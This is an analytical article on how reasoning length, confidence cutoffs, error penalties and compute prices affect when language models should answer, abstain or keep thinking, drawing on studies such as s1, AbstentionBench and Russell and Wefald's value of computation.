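On a hard problem, a few thousand reasoning tokens may raise a model's chance of being right from 30% to 90%, which is enough to pass most answer thresholds. In 2025, Jurayj and colleagues tested two open models that could abstain and found that longer reasoning gave them more answers worth releasing. In the same year, researchers at Meta found that reasoning models were worse than ordinary ones at declining questions that have no answer. The two results are compatible because extra reasoning can find an answer only if one exists.

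### Fixing the length of the reasoning

A reasoning model normally ends its own reasoning by writing a special marker, and then gives its answer. Budget forcing, a method introduced by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, overrides this in two ways:

- If the reasoning reaches a token limit, the software inserts the marker, and the model has to answer from whatever it has worked out so far.
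- If the model tries to stop too early, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model carries on and often checks its work.

In one of their examples, the model counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got three.

Their own model, s1-32B, is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that they trained on 1,000 worked solutions. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems. Accuracy levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

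Jurayj and colleagues used both kinds of forcing to give s1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B exact budgets on the same 30 problems. The budgets ran from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. At each budget, they used the product of the answer tokens' probabilities as the confidence score. Every answer is a three-digit number from 000 to 999, so differences in answer length could not distort the scores.

The system released an answer only if its confidence exceeded a cutoff of 0, 0.5 or 0.95. At a cutoff of 0 it released every answer, and most researchers report the benefits of longer reasoning under this setting.

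### More answers, but a smaller share of them right

With a cutoff of 0, both models became more accurate as the budget grew. With a cutoff of 0.95, they answered nothing at the lowest budgets, then answered a few problems with very high accuracy as the budget grew. At still larger budgets, they answered more problems but got a smaller share of them right.

The score may still be rising when that happens, even though it can look like a failure of longer reasoning. The table shows an invented system that attempts 30 problems with a fixed confidence cutoff.

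| Budget (tokens) | Answered | Right | Share of answers right | Points at *L* = 1 | Points at *L* = 3 | Points at *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 10 | 8 | −9 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 16 | 80% | 12 | 4 | −64 |

Going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens adds eight answers, five of them right. This 63% lowers the overall share of right answers but exceeds the 50% threshold at *L* = 1, so the score rises. At *L* = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the system scores higher if it stops at 4,000 tokens. If the earlier answers stay the same and compute is free, a larger budget raises the score whenever the share of right answers among the added ones exceeds *t*.

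The earlier answers may not stay the same, since a model that keeps thinking can talk itself out of a correct answer. Jurayj and colleagues looked for this by tracking confidence over time. R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers rose with the budget, even as it solved more problems. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, ran the same two models for up to 16,000 tokens and report that abandoned correct answers eventually outnumber new solutions. (Their percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of problems, so the exact figures are doubtful.)

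The other main result is that the comparison between the models depended on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, s1-32B and R1-32B improved with budget at about the same rate. At Jeopardy odds, the 0.95 cutoff raised both models' scores considerably, and R1-32B scored much higher than s1-32B at the larger budgets. Their scores also diverged at High-Stakes odds.

Suppose two models each solve 15 of 30 problems. With a confidence cutoff of 0.95, one releases 12 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and the other releases 12 right and 9 wrong. Both score 15 when they answer everything and errors carry no penalty, but at *L* = 1 their filtered scores are 10 and 3. The second model scores lower because its confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are right. Jurayj and colleagues found the same weakness in s1-32B and ask researchers to report results at Jeopardy odds alongside ordinary accuracy.

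### How much the experiment can support

The smooth curves make the results look more certain than they are, because they come from only thirty problems. If a model answers ten of them and gets nine right, its true accuracy on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Testing 76 budgets adds little evidence, because the problems are the same each time and, with random sampling switched off, a longer run mostly continues the reasoning of a shorter one.

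The choice of problems also favoured longer reasoning. Jurayj and colleagues picked AIME because extra reasoning helps most consistently there, so their results show what can happen when extra reasoning helps, but they don't measure how often it does.

The 0.95 cutoff suits High-Stakes odds better than Jeopardy odds, where the right cutoff is 0.5 if confidence is calibrated. It still scored higher than releasing every answer at Jeopardy odds, so fewer than half of the withheld answers were correct. This doesn't show that 0.95 is the best cutoff, and Jurayj and colleagues don't claim it is.

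Token probabilities may also measure whether the model has settled on an answer rather than how likely that answer is to be right. Once the reasoning reaches "so the answer is 204", the model only has to copy the number, so its answer tokens will have probabilities near 1 whether or not 204 is correct. If the model is forced to stop halfway through, several candidates are still open and the probability is split among them. Part of the rise in confidence with budget therefore probably reflects whether the model has finished reasoning, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the solution is correct.

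The scoring rule in this experiment didn't account for compute. In the invented example, moving from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens gains 5 points at *L* = 1 and uses 90,000 extra tokens, while moving from 4,000 to 8,000 gains only 2 points and uses another 120,000. Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on the price of compute.

### A larger test on newer models

In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) tested two newer but smaller models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B, with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. They used 500 mathematics problems from the DAPO collection and 300 from Omni-MATH, which is harder for these models. They forced an answer at the limit but never added "Wait", so the models could finish early.

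The first four rows below show the original models with a forced stop. The last four show models that Chen and Li retrained to solve problems within the limit and gave a confidence cutoff. Their confidence score is an average over the least expected tokens in the text after the reasoning ends. They set the cutoff on separate labelled problems from the same source, aiming to give wrong answers to at most 6.5% of all questions. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

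| Model and problems | Right / wrong, 4,000 tokens | Right / wrong, 8,000 tokens | Share of answers right | Points per 100 at *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forced stop only* | | | | |
| 4B, DAPO | 21.2% / 2.4% | 28.0% / 1.0% | 90% → 97% | 18.8 → 27.0 |
| 8B, DAPO | 28.6% / 10.6% | 53.2% / 14.6% | 73% → 78% | 18.0 → 38.6 |
| 4B, Omni-MATH | 10.3% / 1.7% | 14.3% / 2.7% | 86% → 84% | 8.6 → 11.6 |
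| 8B, Omni-MATH | 22.7% / 18.7% | 31.0% / 31.3% | 55% → 50% | 4.0 → −0.3 |
| *Retrained, with cutoff* | | | | |
| 4B, DAPO | 47.9% / 5.0% | 57.6% / 6.3% | 91% → 90% | 42.9 → 51.3 |
| 8B, DAPO | 33.9% / 7.1% | 39.1% / 5.9% | 83% → 87% | 26.8 → 33.2 |
| 4B, Omni-MATH | 17.8% / 3.7% | 24.3% / 5.8% | 83% → 81% | 14.1 → 18.5 |
| 8B, Omni-MATH | 16.7% / 5.8% | 18.0% / 6.5% | 74% → 73% | 10.8 → 11.5 |

With the cutoff, doubling the limit raised the score in all four cases, although the share of right answers fell slightly in three of them. Jurayj and colleagues described the same pattern on 30 problems, and here it appears on 800. Chen and Li retrained the models and chose a new cutoff for each limit, so this isn't an exact replication. The benefit depends on the penalty. At *L* = 3, doubling the limit still helped on DAPO, but on Omni-MATH it made almost no difference to the 4B model's score and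 slightly lowered the 8B model's.

Without a cutoff, longer reasoning could make results worse. On Omni-MATH, the 8B model gave about 8 more right answers per 100 questions, but also almost 13 more wrong ones.

Chen and Li also ran the models without forcing an answer, so a model that hit the token limit gave no answer. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the 8B model got 35.4% of DAPO questions right and only 0.8% wrong. Forcing answers from unfinished reasoning raised the share right by 17.8 points and the share wrong by 13.8. About 56% of these extra answers were right, so they are worth having at *L* = 1 but not at *L* = 3. Whether a model finished reasoning within the limit is evidently a strong sign of whether to trust its answer, and an experiment that forces every answer needs a confidence score to recover that information.

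### Questions that have no answer

All the problems in these experiments have solutions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that a model should decline to answer directly. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. Some have unknown answers or false premises, some are subjective or out of date, and others lack essential context or are unclear about what the user wants. To get more questions in mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from existing tests and deleted everything except the final question.

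A language-model judge classified each reply as an abstention or not. It counted "I don't know", requests for clarification, clear caveats and corrections of a false premise as abstentions. The table compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they are based on. It also includes OpenAI's o1, which has no such counterpart in the study.

| Model | Right, of answerable questions | Declined, of unanswerable questions |
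|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80% | 66% |

The reasoning versions were slightly more accurate, but the share of unanswerable questions they declined was 20 percentage points lower in one case and 28 in the other. The average of these drops, 24 points, appears to be the source of the benchmark's headline figure of 24%. The loss also occurred in mathematics and science, where reasoning models usually do best.

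The evidence about reasoning length is more mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues limited s1.1's reasoning to between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Longer limits raised its accuracy, while its abstention rate on unanswerable questions stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. o1 declined to answer 63% of science questions at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, and its abstention rate barely changed on two mathematics sets. Most of the harm may therefore come from how developers train reasoning models rather than from how long the models reason. Both s1.1 and R1 Distill learned by imitating worked solutions, which nearly always end in an answer.

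The method probably exaggerated the gap, because the software inserted the words "Final Answer" between the reasoning models' reasoning and their replies. Those words imply that an answer exists, and the ordinary models received no such cue. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but that check used replies from just two models, both ordinary.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap without the cue. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, which could write up to 10,000 tokens. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary versions showed the opposite pattern.

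*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) isolated the effect of thinking by switching it on and off in the same 13 models. Its unanswerable questions are about items added to the video game *Minecraft* after a cutoff date. When the models had no access to documents, thinking significantly reduced correct abstentions in eight of them, by 14 percentage points on average, and increased them in none. When they had documents, the effect varied by model.

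When models stopped abstaining, they mostly denied that the thing they were asked about existed. For example, when asked about copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B replied that the game has no such item. Thakur and colleagues do not count this as abstaining, because the model had no way to know what the game's makers had added since its training. A user who has just seen the item in the game would rightly consider the reply an error, but the paper's finding about thinking changes under a looser rule that counts such replies as abstentions.

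### Why longer reasoning helps on some questions only

Jurayj et al. and Kirichenko et al. used closely related models and stopped them in the same way. Their results probably differ because they used different questions and because different things made the system abstain.

On an AIME problem, extra reasoning can find the solution or expose a mistake. When a problem lacks a necessary number, a model can reach an answer only by making up the number. Reasoning models often do this even after noticing the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models have an internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. When Tsvilodub and colleagues trained models with a reward that discouraged reasoning past this point,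 abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on other benchmarks.

The two studies also produced abstentions differently. Jurayj and colleagues withheld answers whose probability fell below a cutoff, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues relied on the model to decline in words. A cutoff might not help when a question lacks necessary information. If the question omits the dog's weight, a model that assumes 10 kilograms can multiply correctly and be almost certain of "50 mg". Neither study tested a confidence cutoff on unanswerable questions, so this is a guess.

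Longer reasoning also can't supply obscure facts that a model never learned, such as someone's birthday. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without letting them search. For most of them, longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy, and for several it increased errors. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points when its reasoning became over eight times as long. Of these new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined at lower reasoning effort. In one case, the model went from a tentative "maybe in 2005" to near certainty as it made up supporting details.

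Some models did the opposite. Grok-3 mini's error rate on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 percentage points with more reasoning effort, mainly because it declined more often. On factual questions, extra reasoning seems mostly to change how often a model answers, and the direction of the change depends on the model.

Studies of calibration are split as well. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of answerable questions, and found better calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, R1-32B was right about as often as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its calibration error was 0.042 compared with 0.129. (The published figures for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical, which is probably a copying mistake.)

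By contrast, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. The models had to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and a system that could search for evidence was right 89.3%. This fits the results on obscure facts, since the models lacked information that more reasoning could not provide.

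Whether a reasoning model is the better choice therefore depends partly on how many of its questions have no answer. If every reply to an answerable question is either right or wrong, s1.1 gets 5 more right than Qwen2.5 32B per 100 answerable questions, which gains 10 points at *L* = 1. It also makes 28 more errors per 100 unanswerable questions, which loses 28 points. The two models tie when about 26% of the questions are unanswerable, or about 19% at *L* = 3.

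Half the questions in UtilityBench are unanswerable, which may help explain why Lei and colleagues found no consistent benefit from thinking. An evaluator choosing a reasoning budget for a product should test it on both answerable and unanswerable questions, in roughly the proportions users will ask them, and report results for each kind separately.

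## Charging for compute with the same decision rule

To judge whether longer reasoning is worth the compute it uses, an evaluator needs a penalty for compute as well as the penalty that *L* sets for errors.

### Net utility

The simplest way to include compute is to subtract its cost from the score:

net utility = expected score − λ × compute.

The compute price, λ, is the number of points charged per unit of compute, here 1,000 reasoning tokens. At λ = 0.02, an answer worth 0.8 points on average that takes 10,000 tokens has a net utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to control a reasoning model and describe λ as the user's cost sensitivity.

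If another *k* thousand tokens would raise the expected score by *g* points, net utility changes by *g* − λ*k*, so the system should continue while *g* is greater than λ*k*. At λ = 0.02, another 5,000 tokens subtract 0.1 points from net utility. If errors carry no penalty, those tokens have to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. If *L* = 3 and the system will answer either way, a rise of 2.5 percentage points is enough to break even, because turning a wrong answer into a right one gains 1 + *L* = 4 points.

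Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, derive the same rule for very small increments. The best budget is where the slope of the accuracy curve equals λ times the cost of one more token. If returns to thinking diminish, the accuracy gained from an extra token exceeds this charge before that point and falls below it afterward.

| | Whether to answer | Whether to keep thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Price that the evaluator sets | *L* | λ |
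| Quantity that the system estimates | Chance of being right, *p* | Expected gain from more thinking |
| Rule | Answer if *p* ≥ *L*/(1 + *L*) | Continue if the gain exceeds λ × compute |
| When the user pays | Only if the answer is wrong | Always |

### The price at which two budgets tie

Two budgets have equal net utility when λ equals the difference in score divided by the difference in compute. The larger budget is better below this crossover price, and the smaller one is better above it.

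In the earlier invented example with 30 problems, going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens per problem at *L* = 1 gained 5 points and used 90,000 additional tokens. The crossover price is therefore 0.056 points per 1,000 tokens. The second increase, to 8,000, gained 2 points and used 120,000 additional tokens, so its crossover price is 0.017. A user with λ = 0.03 should therefore choose 4,000 tokens per problem. At *L* = 3 the second increase lowered the score, so it isn't worth making at any positive price.

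*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results that allow the same calculation for a real model. The researchers sampled 1 to 16 responses per question from DeepSeek-V3, took a majority vote, and trained a small classifier to choose how many to sample. The table shows its results on competition mathematics. Prices are in points per extra response, and wrong answers carry no penalty.

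| Average responses per question | Accuracy | Crossover price with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 51.8% | |
| 1.45 | 55.0% | 0.071 |
| 1.87 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| 2.73 | 57.5% | 0.015 |

Each extra response buys less than the one before. A user with λ = 0.02 per response should choose the third row. (There were only 200 questions, so the later steps are uncertain.)

*VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, describes a test of stopping a single line of reasoning early. On 387 questions, the model's current answer was read off repeatedly and treated as settled once four readings in a row agreed. Stopping there and having the model write its answer gave 49.4% accuracy. Letting it keep thinking gave 53.2% and took 2,388 more tokens. The difference, 3.9 percentage points before rounding, gives a crossover price of 0.016 points per 1,000 tokens. The 95% interval for the difference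 runs from 0.5 to 7.3 percentage points, so the crossover price could be from about 0.002 to 0.031. The crossover price also depends on the penalty, and rises to 0.065 at *L* = 3 if the system answers every question.

### Russell and Wefald's value of computation

The idea of computing only while it is worthwhile is much older than language models. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), James Matheson drew on work on the value of information to note in 1968 that decision theory could be used to choose what to compute, and I. J. Good independently suggested using the idea to control a chess program's search.

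Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its standard form in 1991. According to the summary in *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computation involved. When no computation has a positive value, the system should stop and act.

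*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) applied this to the board game Othello. The program kept expanding whichever position had the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the computation, and made its move once no position had a net benefit above zero. It won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, while examining about 76,000 positions to the opponent's 4.6 million, a roughly sixtyfold reduction. Eight games are too few to show that it played better.

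Much of the saving came from skipping computations that could not change the move. Such a computation has no benefit, however much it might reveal about a position. The same principle determines when a language model should check its work.

### Answer, abstain or think on

A system that can abstain and can also buy more compute has three options at each point:

- abstain, which is worth 0
- answer, which is worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*)
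- think on, which is worth the expected value of the better of the first two options afterwards, minus λ times the compute used.

(If the system could think several more times, the third option would also include the chance to do so.)

In a hypothetical example, a model has an answer with a 60% chance of being right. A check will not change the answer, but it will move that chance to 90% or 30% with equal probability.

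At *L* = 1, answering immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. After a favourable check, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After an unfavourable one, it would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the system abstains and gets 0. The check raises the average from 0.2 to 0.4, so it is worth 0.2 points before the cost of compute.

The table repeats this for other penalties. The last column is for a more useful computation that can also replace the answer. Where the check would have lowered the chance of being correct to 30%, this computation finds a different answer with a 60% chance.

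| *L* | Answer now | Best option now | Expected score with the check | Worth of the check | Worth if it can also replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Answer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Answer | 0.425 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Answer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | Either | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | −0.6 | Abstain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | −1.8 | Abstain | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
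| 9 | −3 | Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the check is worthless because the system will give the same answer whatever the result. It remains worthless until the penalty *L* exceeds 0.43, above which a 30% chance of being right no longer justifies answering. The check is worth most at *L* = 1.5, where answering and abstaining would be equally good without it. Above 1.5, raising the penalty reduces the check's value, and so reduces the compute worth spending on it. At *L* = 9 or more, the check is worthless again because even a 90% chance of being right does no better than break even.

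Thinking that can improve the answer has value even at *L* = 0, because a better answer earns more points whether or not errors are penalised. Ordinary accuracy tests reward this kind of thinking. A pure check, like the agreement check that Kalai and colleagues tested, has value only because it lets the system abstain.

Now suppose the check takes 2,000 tokens at λ = 0.05, which deducts 0.1 points. The check is worth running only if *L* is between about 0.71 and 7. The system should answer immediately if *L* is below that range and abstain immediately if it is above.

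Hay and colleagues prove more generally that if one option has a fixed, known value, there is a single range of that value in which further computation is worthwhile, and outside it the system should stop. Abstaining is such an option when a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*. If the range isn't empty, it includes the value at which the fixed option is as good as the best alternative. The result holds when each computation subtracts the same amount from the score.

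Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study a system that can abstain partway through its reasoning. They use the same reward scale but don't charge for tokens. Their rule stops the reasoning and abstains once the estimated chance of reaching a right answer falls below the reward for abstaining, so any saving in compute is a by-product of the decision to abstain.

On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 answered 43% correctly when it never abstained. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, the paper's rule raised its accuracy on the rest to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative tested. Phi-3, a weaker model that started at 16%, reached 64% with the paper's rule and 34% with the best alternative. Deciding before any reasoning saves the most tokens, and the paper's rule kept 92–95% of that saving at this abstention rate.

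But the rule can stop too early. In the worked example at *L* = 3, abstaining earns 0.75 and the chance of a right answer is only 0.6, so the rule would abstain before the check and forgo the 0.3 points the check is worth. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this "option value of waiting". Their proof that the rule beats a decision at one fixed point deducts for lines of reasoning that would have recovered.

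### Where the parallel breaks down

The user pays for compute whether or not the answer is right, but the error penalty applies only to wrong answers. A system that thinks for 10,000 tokens at λ = 0.02 and then abstains therefore scores −0.2, not 0. Only a system that abstains at once matches the always-abstain baseline. The difference may be large on hard questions, since Davidov and colleagues cite evidence that wrong reasoning tends to be longer than correct reasoning.

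Tokens the system has already used should not affect whether it answers. The answer threshold stays the same, and answering below it to justify those tokens only adds to the loss.

The value of a perfect check limits how much compute the system should use to check one answer. A perfect check would tell the system to answer when it is right and abstain when it is wrong, for an expected score of *p*. The check is worth the smaller of *p* and *L*(1 − *p*), or 0.6 points in the example at *L* = 3. At λ = 0.05, the system should therefore never plan to use more than 12,000 tokens on average. If further thinking could also find a better answer, the limit is 1 point minus the expected score of the best current option.

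This ceiling applies to the average, and a particular run may rightly exceed it. Hay and colleagues give an example in which each simulation either doubles or halves the odds that one option is better than another. A success followed by a failure returns the odds to where they started. If another simulation was worth running at the start, it is still worth running now, because the compute already used can't be recovered. The best policy therefore sets no fixed limit on the length of a run, though very long runs are very unlikely.

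A system needs only its current chance of being right to decide whether to answer, but to decide whether to keep thinking, it must predict how more thinking would change that chance or the answer itself. For example, a model might have a 60% chance of being right about both a half-remembered birthday and an unfinished calculation. More thinking is unlikely to help with the birthday but may well settle the calculation.

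A stable answer isn't a reliable signal to stop either. In the *VERS* test, returning the settled answer was 13.7 percentage points less accurate than letting the model continue reasoning. Stopping the reasoning and having the model write a final answer reduced accuracy by 3.9 points overall and by 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong, so some of the later reasoning was correcting mistakes.

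*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which compares how people and models respond to difficulty, proposes measuring how much thinking helps by randomly assigning reasoning budgets while holding the model and question fixed. Without random assignment, harder questions may get longer reasoning, and a simple comparison of long and short responses can then make thinking look harmful even when it helps.

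The simplest forecast assumes that the system will stop after the next step, so it can miss improvements that take several steps. Suppose each response to a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the system takes a majority vote, breaking ties at random. With two responses the vote is still right 60% of the time, so a second response appears worthless. With three, it is right 64.8% of the time. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses none, the two extra responses are worth generating together when the charge for each is below 0.024 points. Zhai and colleagues likewise found that, on real questions, giving each one two responses instead of one left DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at about 52%.

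Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already shown that the one-step assumption does not hold in general. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy continues whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, so the rule may stop too soon but never too late. Callaway and colleagues compared the one-step rule with a learned policy that also considered the value of perfect information. They used a simple prediction task that gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a deduction for each piece of evidence. Where the best policy gathered more than one piece, the learned policy scored 20.3% higher on average than the one-step rule.

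More elaborate forecasts can use up the compute they are meant to save. *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (2026) points out that a controller may use more compute estimating the value of another document search than it would save by skipping the search. The compute total should therefore include the compute used for forecasting.

The last difference is that λ is an exchange rate between tokens and points, whereas *L* has no units because it compares two outcomes of the same question. The right rate depends on the model, the user and the question. Zabounidis and colleagues give the example of a system deciding whether a fruit is edible. If the fruit spoils before the system answers, a correct answer is useless to someone who wants to eat it, but a botanist compiling an encyclopaedia would lose nothing by the delay.

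The exchange rate also distinguishes two meanings of "high stakes". If a right answer gains ten times as much and a wrong one loses ten times as much, *L* and the answer threshold stay the same. The gain from thinking grows tenfold, but the charge per token does not change. This is equivalent to dividing λ by ten, so it can justify more thinking but never less. Raising *L* alone does not guarantee this, as the worked example shows.

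### A price or a fixed budget

Many organisations limit compute with a budget instead of a price. A company with a fixed number of processors might allow an average of 4,000 tokens per question, and then has to decide how to divide the total among the questions.

The two approaches allocate compute in the same way when returns to thinking diminish smoothly, since every budget then has a matching price. Zhai and colleagues start with an average budget and look for the price λ that uses it up, called a shadow price because nobody has to pay it. For a given λ, each question gets the number of responses that maximizes accuracy minus λ times cost. If the total is over budget, they raise λ; if it is under, they lower it.

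*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the token limit of a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stayed near zero until the limit was long enough for a solution, then rose steeply and levelled off. On such a curve, a rule that compares only the gain from the next few tokens with their price would stop at the beginning, where the slope is zero. The system has to compare the total gain from reaching a solution with the total cost instead.

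Suppose a model faces ten identical questions, and wrong answers carry no penalty. It has no chance of solving a question with fewer than 4,000 tokens, and an 80% chance with 4,000 or more. Spending 4,000 tokens on a question therefore gains 0.8 points on average, so the crossover price is 0.2 points per 1,000 tokens.

| Policy | Tokens used | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any price below 0.2 | 40,000 | 8 |
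| Any price above 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget of 22,000, split equally | 22,000 | 0 |
| Budget of 22,000, spent on five questions | 20,000 | 4 |

No price makes the system spend about half of the full amount, except at exactly 0.2, where there is a tie. A budget can, but only by attempting some questions and abandoning others that are just as promising. Splitting the budget equally among the questions wastes all of it. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that hard questions whose benefit can never match the shadow price should get no tokens. When tokens were scarce, their method reached up to three times the accuracy of an equal split.

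Zhai and colleagues state that the price and budget problems have exactly the same optimum on any finite set of questions, but this holds only if the system may choose budgets at random. In the example, a budget of 22,000 tokens is enough for five and a half attempts. A system that attempts five questions half of the time and six the other half stays within the budget on average and gets 4.4 right answers, while a system with a strict limit gets 4. The difference is at most about one question's worth of compute, so it hardly matters across thousands of questions, but it can matter for a single long task that needs most of the budget.

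Even with smooth returns, a fixed price and a fixed budget lead to different spending when the questions change. If a harder set would benefit from more thinking, total spending rises under a fixed price. Under a fixed budget, total spending stays the same but the shadow price rises, so a question that would have received 8,000 tokens among easy questions might receive none among hard ones. A price is useful to an evaluator because a model's score on one question does not depend on which other questions are in the test. A budget is better for testing a system that will run under the same limit.

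Wu, Xie and colleagues express the allocation differently, as a lower token price for harder questions. They assume that harder questions gain at least as much from extra compute as easier ones. This can be reasonable for problems the model can solve, but it fails for those it cannot solve however many tokens it uses.

### Prices in dollars

Zellinger and Thomson avoid comparing points with tokens by expressing everything in dollars. They subtract their prices for errors and abstentions, the bill for the tokens, and a price of delay multiplied by the time taken.

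These prices convert directly to λ and *L*. On the error-penalty scale, a correct answer scores one point more than an abstention. A correct answer costs nothing beyond compute, so one point is worth the price of an abstention. In the medical example, where an error costs $333 and passing a case to a doctor costs $50, one point is worth $50. OpenAI's o3 cost $8 per million output tokens in June 2025, or 0.8 cents per 1,000, so λ is about 0.00016 points per 1,000 tokens.

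With these prices, the check in the worked example is worth about $8. It lowers the average cost per case from $50, the cost of passing every case on, to about $42, because the system can answer half of the cases at an expected cost of $33 each and pass on the rest. A check of 2,000 tokens would cost 1.6 cents. If it also delayed the answer by a minute, the delay would cost $1 at the rate Zellinger and Thomson suggest for medical note-taking, over 60 times as much as the tokens. When a single user is waiting for a reply, λ may therefore reflect the cost of time more than the cost of tokens.

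Their main experiment compared three reasoning models with three ordinary ones on 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long. A second experiment tested cascades, in which one model answers first and passes the question to a larger model if its own confidence is low. The table shows the price of an error above which the more thorough option was better.

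| Price of delay | Reasoning model beats ordinary model | Large model alone beats cascade |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| $0.50 per minute | not reported | $10 |
| Up to $5 per minute | $10 | not reported |
| $10 per minute | $100 | $1,000 |

The paper reports some of these figures inconsistently. When delay is free, the break-even price is $0.01 in the abstract, introduction and conclusion but $0.20 in the results section. When delay is priced at $10 per minute, the break-even price is $10 in the introduction but $100 in the results section. The table uses the figures from the results section. Even $0.20 is far less than the cost of most mistakes at work. If an error means that someone has to repeat a five-minute task, it costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

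A break-even price of error reverses the crossover price calculation. It is the extra cost divided by the reduction in the error rate. If the tokens in the *VERS* test, which came from a different model, were billed at o3's 2025 price, the 2,388 extra tokens would cost 1.9 cents and remove 3.9 percentage points of error. They would be worth buying if an error cost more than about 49 cents. An evaluator can use this calculation to turn a token count into a figure that a customer can judge.

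Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available. Their results support this for hard problems where delay costs little money. They did not test abstention, although their framework includes it, and a system that could decline to answer might have a different break-even price. The MATH problems were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Zellinger and Thomson exclude uses such as popular websites, where even a tenth of a second of delay can drive customers away.

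The evidence against cascades is weaker. Each first model they tried cost more per output token than the large model, Qwen3 235B, so a cascade could save money only by writing fewer tokens. One cascade was also a clear exception. With Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, it beat the large model alone in most scenarios, including some where an error cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 was a weak model on its own, but it was better at recognising its own mistakes. (It also graded all the answers, which may have flattered it, though Zellinger and Thomson think the effect was limited.)

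Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a measure that doesn't require a price for errors. They calculate the expected cost of generating one correct solution and compare it with the cost of hiring a human expert. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and is right half of the time has a cost-of-pass of 2 cents. One that costs 4 cents per attempt and is right 90% of the time has a cost-of-pass of about 4.4 cents, so the first model looks better.

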